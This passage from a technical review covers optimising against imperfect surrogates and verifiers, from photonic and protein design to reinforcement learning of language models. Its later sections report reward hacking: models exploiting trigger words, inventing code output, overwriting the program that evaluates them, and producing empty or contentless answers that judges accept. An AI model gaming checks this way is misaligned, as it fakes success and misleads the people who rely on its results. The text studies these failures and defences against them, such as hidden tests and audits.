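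$$J_{\hat{f}}^{\top}\left(f(x) - y\right) .$$

For example, suppose the true process is $f(x) = x$, the surrogate is $\hat{f}(x) = 1.05x$ and the target is 10. Ordinary tandem training stops when $1.05x = 10$, at $x \approx 9.52$. In the second phase, the signal is $1.05(x - 10)$, which is zero only at the correct answer, $x = 10$. The surrogate's 5% error now affects only the size of the steps. A worse surrogate could still give a derivative with the wrong sign, which would drive the generator away from the answer, or a derivative of zero, which would stop training too early.

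Xie and colleagues report that the second phase improved accuracy on their test set. However, this phase runs the solver for every structure at every step, so it loses much of the speed that a surrogate offers. They evaluated the final device only in two-dimensional simulations, so any error in the solver itself remains in the design.

### A second simulator held out for testing

A simulator that played no part in training or selection gives a less biased score. Suppose simulator A selects the best of 1,000 equally good designs and simulator B then scores the winner. A's score for the winner is too high by 3.2 on average. B's score is correct on average if its errors are independent of A's, but too high by $3.2\rho$ if the errors have a correlation of $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, B's score is too high by 1.6, half of A's bias.

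For Wicky and colleagues, simulator B was the updated RoseTTAFold, which would have rejected most of the failed sequences before anyone made them. It was trained on many of the same known structures as AlphaFold2, so its errors were probably not independent of AlphaFold2's, but they differed enough to be useful. The single-chain AlphaFold2 in BindCraft is more closely related to the network used for optimisation and may share more of its errors.

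Using the second simulator to select designs makes it part of the search. If an engineer takes 100 designs with equal scores from A and keeps the one with the best score from B, B's score for that design is too high by about 2.5, as A's would have been. The engineer then needs a third simulator or an experiment for an unbiased estimate.

Using one predictor for both design and testing can make a method look better than it is. *AlphaDesign* describes a method that uses AlphaFold both to design binders and to test them. Under standard criteria, 39.1% of its 50-amino-acid binders passed, and it beat a rival method, RFdiffusion, on all but one target. Under stricter criteria, the pass rate fell to 6%. These pass rates are computational, and the comparison with RFdiffusion may favour the AlphaFold-based method because it had optimised for the test.

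A second score can be independent of the first and still miss failures if it measures the wrong thing. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* examines failed binders for the SARS-CoV-2 virus. AlphaFold2 gave their predicted structures confidence scores as high as those of working binders, so low confidence in the fold did not explain the failures. *Stabilizing Plasmodium falciparum proteins for small molecule drug discovery* found that AlphaFold2 gave high confidence scores to all the redesigned proteins, including those that later performed poorly.

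Applying a test to designs with known experimental results shows whether it is useful. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* adopts a test based on AlphaFold3, whose accuracy other researchers had measured on binders for 11 design problems. The test identified successful binders to some extent but had a high rate of false positives. Those binders came from Rosetta, and a generator optimised against an AlphaFold model might produce false positives more often, so the measured rate may not apply to it.

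### Training the forward model together with the generator

Continuing to train the surrogate alongside the generator, the compromise mentioned earlier, lets the surrogate adapt to the generator's outputs. *Inverse design of nano-photonic wavelength demultiplexer with a deep neural network approach* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tests this on a chip component that sends different wavelengths of light to different outputs. The design is a grid of 400 pixels, each with or without a hole. The researchers also passed the generator's intermediate values through a steep function that pushes them towards 0 or 1, to make them more like the surrogate's original training patterns.

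Joint training raised the share of pixels that matched the known pattern from about 97% to 99%, reducing the number of wrong pixels from 12 to 5. Matching pixels is only an indirect measure of quality, since different patterns can work equally well. A more informative measure is the error in the wavelength at which light switches between outputs, which averaged 2.63 nanometres with joint training and 3.65 with a frozen surrogate. When Yuan and colleagues added 15,000 poor designs to the training data, this error rose to 8.08 nanometres with the frozen surrogate but fell slightly to 2.58 with joint training.

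When the surrogate is no longer fixed, it can learn to return the target for bad designs. Yuan and colleagues' method limits this because its loss also penalises every pixel that differs from the known pattern. Training without paired examples would lack this protection.

Diaw and colleagues limit this exploitation differently, by continuing to train their forward model on real simulation results. They measured consistency by sending known control settings through the forward network and back through a learned inverse. The score, which is 1 for perfect recovery, rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with joint training. The forward model's error on held-out simulations changed much less, from 0.0288 to 0.0266. They caution that the score measures the two networks together, so its rise doesn't by itself show that the forward model has become easier to invert.

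Joint training therefore makes an outside test more important. Yuan and colleagues ran a separate three-dimensional electromagnetic simulation of five designs, and the switching wavelengths were within 5.3 nanometres of their targets. They also built two of the devices and measured switching wavelengths within 3 nanometres of the predictions.

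## When a language model exploits a pass/fail verifier

A pass/fail verifier can accept a wrong answer (a *false pass*) or reject a correct one (a *false rejection*). If a test suite doesn't include an empty list, a program that crashes on empty lists gets a false pass. If an answer checker accepts "0.5" but not "1/2", a correct answer written as "1/2" gets a false rejection. Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to produce whatever the verifier accepts, including false passes.

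### Random errors and errors the model can learn

Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $b$ of correct ones, purely at random. A wrong answer then earns $a$ on average and a correct one earns $1-b$. The difference between them is

$$(1-b) - a = 1 - a - b .$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, the difference is 0.7 instead of 1. Training still moves towards correct answers, but more slowly. It would move away from them only if $a + b$ exceeded 1.

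In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random verifier errors from *systematic* ones, which depend on the question or the answer. For example, a verifier might accept any answer that contains a certain word. The model can learn to trigger this error because it recurs whenever the word appears. It can also learn to avoid a format that causes the verifier to reject correct answers.

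### Two prompts

Consider the limit in which training keeps only accepted answers, in their original proportions. This is the reweighted optimum described earlier, with a very small penalty for leaving the starting model. If a fraction $c$ of the initial answers are correct, a fraction $w$ are wrong but accepted, and there are no false rejections, the final share of correct answers is

$$\frac{c}{c + w} .$$

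| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the start | 20% | 0.01% |
| Wrong but accepted at the start | 1% | 1% |
| Accepted after training | 100% | 100% |
| Correct after training | 95% | 1% |

The verifier accepts 1.25% of wrong answers to the easy prompt and 1.00% of wrong answers to the hard one. But the hard prompt gets 100 false passes for every correct answer, so exploitation concentrates on hard tasks. A larger penalty for moving away from the starting model wouldn't change this ratio.

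Accuracy on the hard prompt still rises a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, even though the verifier is wrong about 99 answers in 100.

The result assumes that the verifier accepts the same wrong answers every time. Suppose it accepts a random 1% of wrong answers, chosen afresh in each training round. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 100, so the share of correct answers on the hard prompt rises from 0.01% to 1%, then 50%, then 99%. Random errors delay learning here, but when the errors are systematic, learning stops after the first round because every remaining answer already passes.

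### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues deliberately added both kinds of error to an otherwise exact verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of the group-relative updates described earlier. The verifier compared each answer with a known one, so this wasn't round-trip training. The table shows the percentage of correct single attempts on 500 new questions.

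| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
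| Accepts anything containing a polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing the name of a programming language | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

"Delay" means that training eventually reaches about the same accuracy as with an exact verifier. That description is too favorable for the random rejections, which left OLMo3-7B more than 13 points behind after 500 steps.

With the 10% tolerance, almost every answer passed by about step 50, which left the models almost nothing to learn from. The approximate answers did no further harm, so accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

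The two trigger words had different effects because models used them in different kinds of answers. Models rewarded for the polite word put it before their ordinary working, which was mostly correct. Models rewarded for naming the programming language wrote code that nobody ran and then made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues predict which triggers cause a collapse using the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have under an exact verifier. If it is negative, answers with the trigger are worse than average. They tried many three-word phrases as triggers and found that a phrase's frequency before training also matters. Two phrases had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The first appeared in 12.8% of initial outputs, and accuracy fell to 2%. The second appeared in 5.9%, and accuracy reached 89% because the model stopped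 using the phrase.

The two-prompt calculation can't produce a collapse, because $c/(c+w)$ is never smaller than $c$. A collapse can happen in real training, probably because a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so strengthening the habit of inventing output also weakens the habit of working through the sum.

A low initial error rate did not guarantee that a verifier was safe to train against. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance by accepting wrong answers on only one side of the true value. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B, apparently because the one-sided reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

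False rejections were much less harmful, even when they were very common. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first was almost every answer. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo3-7B learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified, and both then improved at arithmetic.

These were artificial errors in one simple task. A run with a 32-billion-parameter model gave the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse, but real verifiers may have several interacting faults.

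### Why false passes usually cost more

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that check a model's reasoning one step at a time. The system can request another attempt from the generator after a false rejection, but after a false pass it builds on the mistake.

For example, suppose a solution needs ten steps, the generator gets each step right 10% of the time, and it may try each step up to 50 times. With a perfect verifier, it completes a correct solution 95% of the time. That rate falls only to 91% if the verifier rejects 10% of correct steps, but to 41% if the verifier instead accepts 1% of wrong steps.

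False rejections do serious harm when they leave the model nothing to learn from. If a verifier rejects every answer to a class of questions, the model can't improve on that class by changing the format or language of its answers.

### Programs that pass weak tests

Running a program gives a reliable result for each input tried, so false passes come mainly from inputs the tests leave out. A sorting program that deletes duplicates passes any test suite whose lists contain no duplicates.

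*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) brings together 58 studies of verifier errors, including several measurements of weak tests. HumanEval and MBPP are widely used collections of short Python tasks. Expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold reduced measured success rates by up to 28.9%. MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended set rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so some of the extra tests rejected correct programs.

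A model doesn't necessarily learn to exploit weak tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, training on the original, weak MBPP tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems, and false passes didn't become more common over 800 training steps.

Deliberate search is more effective at finding gaps. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software and tests check the result. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests. A language model was used to write better tests, but 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected the known correct repair.

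Tests also offer little protection if the model can change them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cover, the model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It eventually exploited this in 99.9% of attempts, and only 1.2% of its programs were correct.

Formal proof checkers leave a narrower gap for a model to exploit. They can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

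### Learned judges

A *judge* is a language model that reads an answer and decides whether it is correct. Judges can assess work that no program can run, but they tend to accept too much. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker made no false passes and had a false-rejection rate of 10.4%, while a language-model judge had a false-pass rate of 33.6% and a false-rejection rate of 16.2%. Not every learned verifier is so lenient. One in their survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

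Judges can also accept responses that contain no answer. When researchers gave several judges short, generic text instead of solutions, the average false-pass rate ranged from 6.0% to 80.6%, depending on the judge. Models can learn to exploit this weakness during training. In one run, 94% of the outputs became the same empty opening phrase. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

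A judge can be much more reliable when combined with fixed rules. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for software agents that send messages and manage calendars in a simulated phone. The verifier compares each action that changes something with a correct sequence written by a person. Fixed rules check order, timing and exact details, such as which email the agent answered. A judge checks only flexible content, such as the wording of a message.

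On 450 hand-labelled runs, 53% of the runs that a judge alone accepted had actually succeeded, compared with 99% of those that the combined verifier accepted. Both used the same language model as the judge. But the combined verifier needs a known correct sequence for every task, which is a form of paired example.

The judge could still be exploited. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to send elaborate messages with no useful content, and the judge accepted them. Adding a check on message style stopped this.

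### Better generators make less obvious mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as both generators and judges. The judges saw each problem and a proposed solution but no reference answer. Stronger generators made mistakes that were harder to detect.

Gupta and Joshi report that the judges' true negative rate, the share of wrong answers they reject, was 0.68 for weak generators and 0.17 for strong ones. Harder problems don't seem to explain the difference, because Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and the true negative rate.

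A strong generator makes fewer mistakes, so its accepted answers may still be more accurate overall. But an audit of a judge on a weak model's answers gives little information about how the judge will perform on a stronger model's. The same decline could happen as one model improves during training, but Zhou and colleagues compared different fixed models, so their results don't show that it does.

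The judges did reject correct answers more often on harder problems, with a rate of 49.0% in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest. In the two-prompt example, rejecting half of the correct answers to the hard prompt would halve final accuracy on that prompt to about 0.5%.

### A frozen verifier and a corrected one

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) compare a fixed learned verifier with one they correct using real outcomes. Their first experiment is a small test of search and trains no language model. Each task has a hidden program made of four simple integer operations, such as doubling or squaring. A candidate program's true reward is the fraction of eight test inputs for which it gives the required output.

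The learned verifier predicts this reward without running the program. It is a simple regression on how often each operation, or pair of neighbouring operations, appears, and on the program's length. They fitted it to 1,000 random programs per task. A search then proposed 16 changes to a program at each of 250 steps and moved to the one with the highest score. Averaged over 40 tasks, the final true rewards were:

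- 0.869 when the search ran every candidate
- 0.178 when it used the frozen learned verifier
- 0.297 when it used a learned verifier that they refitted every 25 steps, after running 25 of the programs the search had visited

The frozen verifier's score stopped rising within about 15 steps, and the search stayed with programs that the verifier overrated. Corrections helped, but the verifier was still too simple to predict what most programs do. The comparison is also uneven, because running every candidate takes about 4,000 program runs, while the corrections took 250. These programs are so quick to run that nobody would need a learned verifier in practice.

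The improvement didn't appear in a planned repeat with about 10 billion possible programs, where the same kind of search reached 0.207 with corrections and 0.211 without. Reddy M and Karmakar traced this to the search, which compared new candidates with a score from before the last correction. Rescoring the current program after each correction raised the result to 0.282, but they chose this fix after seeing the failure.

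They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to write programs for MBPP. The first three runs in the table used a learned verifier that returns a graded score. In two of those runs, they refitted the verifier every 25 steps on 10% of the model's recent programs. They labeled these programs by running them in one run and by using a language-model judge in the other.

| Reward during training | Learned score at the end | True reward at the end | Best true reward on the way |
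|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen learned verifier | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Corrected by a judge | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Corrected by running programs | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Running every program | – | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the frozen verifier, the learned score kept rising while the true reward collapsed, and the model ended up writing very short, useless programs. Corrections from real runs preserved much more of the true reward than corrections from the judge, whose labels were off by 0.32 on average.

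Each result comes from a single run. Even the model trained by running every program finished well below its best result, so exploitation probably doesn't explain the whole decline in the other runs. Selection bias in the best results may also account for some of the gap.

### Hidden tests and audits

*Hidden tests* are tests that never affect the training reward. If the reward rises while the hidden-test score stays flat or falls, the model may be exploiting the verifier. For this reason, Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted score next to the training reward.

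Hidden tests help only if they catch mistakes that the training tests miss. If the same person wrote both sets and never thought to include inputs with duplicates, a program that wrongly deletes duplicates passes both. Hidden tests also lose some of their value when researchers use them to choose between models, because of the selection bias described earlier.

In an audit, a person or a more thorough program checks a sample of accepted answers. The audit has to sample answers to hard prompts separately. Suppose 1% of the prompts resemble the hard one in the two-prompt example and the rest resemble the easy one. Before training, only about one accepted answer in 2,000 comes from a hard prompt, so a random sample would probably include none. Checking even one accepted answer to a hard prompt would almost certainly reveal a mistake.

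Audits can also show which tests to repair. In one experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, checking 16 programs per task was enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false passes.

An audit before training can miss verifier errors that the model later learns to trigger. In the arithmetic experiments, the initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly, so audits need to continue on the model's new answers.

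### Stopping early

Stopping the frozen-verifier run at its best point would have given a true reward of about 0.617, compared with 0.063 at the end, and better than the final result of any other run in the table. But the learned score kept rising, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Finding that point requires a trusted measurement of the true reward, at least on a sample.

The corrected verifier's errors on newly run programs were almost unrelated to how far the learned score was above the true reward, with a rank correlation of 0.06 over 15 corrections. Reddy M and Karmakar had expected larger errors when this gap was larger, and hoped to use the errors as a warning of it.

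Stopping early doesn't help when accuracy plateaus rather than falls. It saves computation, but the model still hasn't learned the task. On a hard prompt, the model may have learned to produce wrong answers that pass the verifier before it ever produced a correct one.

### What updating the verifier costs

Retraining a verifier on answers it wrongly accepted can remove known weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained on such inputs, which prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

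An update also has to change how the verifier ranks answers. Lowering every score equally leaves the same answer on top. Reddy M and Karmakar point out that no adjustment that preserves the order of the scores can improve selection.

In one set of small program-search tests, the most useful programs to label were those the verifier itself had selected. The verifier did better with 150 of these labels than with 1,500 labels on random programs. This advantage may not be general, because it disappeared on real Python code, where 240 labels on selected programs did no better than 720 on random ones.

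Another option is to use a trusted verifier for some of the training steps. In the arithmetic task, Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact verifier every tenth step meant that training was only delayed where it would otherwise have plateaued. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct working. The faulty verifier then passed everything, so the models learned only from the exact one.

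All of these methods give up some of the benefits of a fixed verifier. After an update, the same answer may get a different score, so a rising reward no longer shows that the model is improving. The failed repeat of the search experiment shows that mixing old and new scores can also disrupt the optimisation. If the labels used for an update are wrong, the verifier learns those mistakes, as it did with the judge's labels.

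Updating the verifier therefore requires a trusted source of truth, which for a program might be a slower and more complete set of tests. In the language-model experiment, training with the corrected verifier reached 86% of the final true reward achieved by running every program, with about a tenth as many runs. For step-by-step reasoning, the main method of Balcan and colleagues needs an expert to point out the first wrong step in a solution. They show that a small set of correct solutions to each training problem can replace the expert, but someone then has to supply the paired examples that a fixed verifier was meant to make unnecessary.
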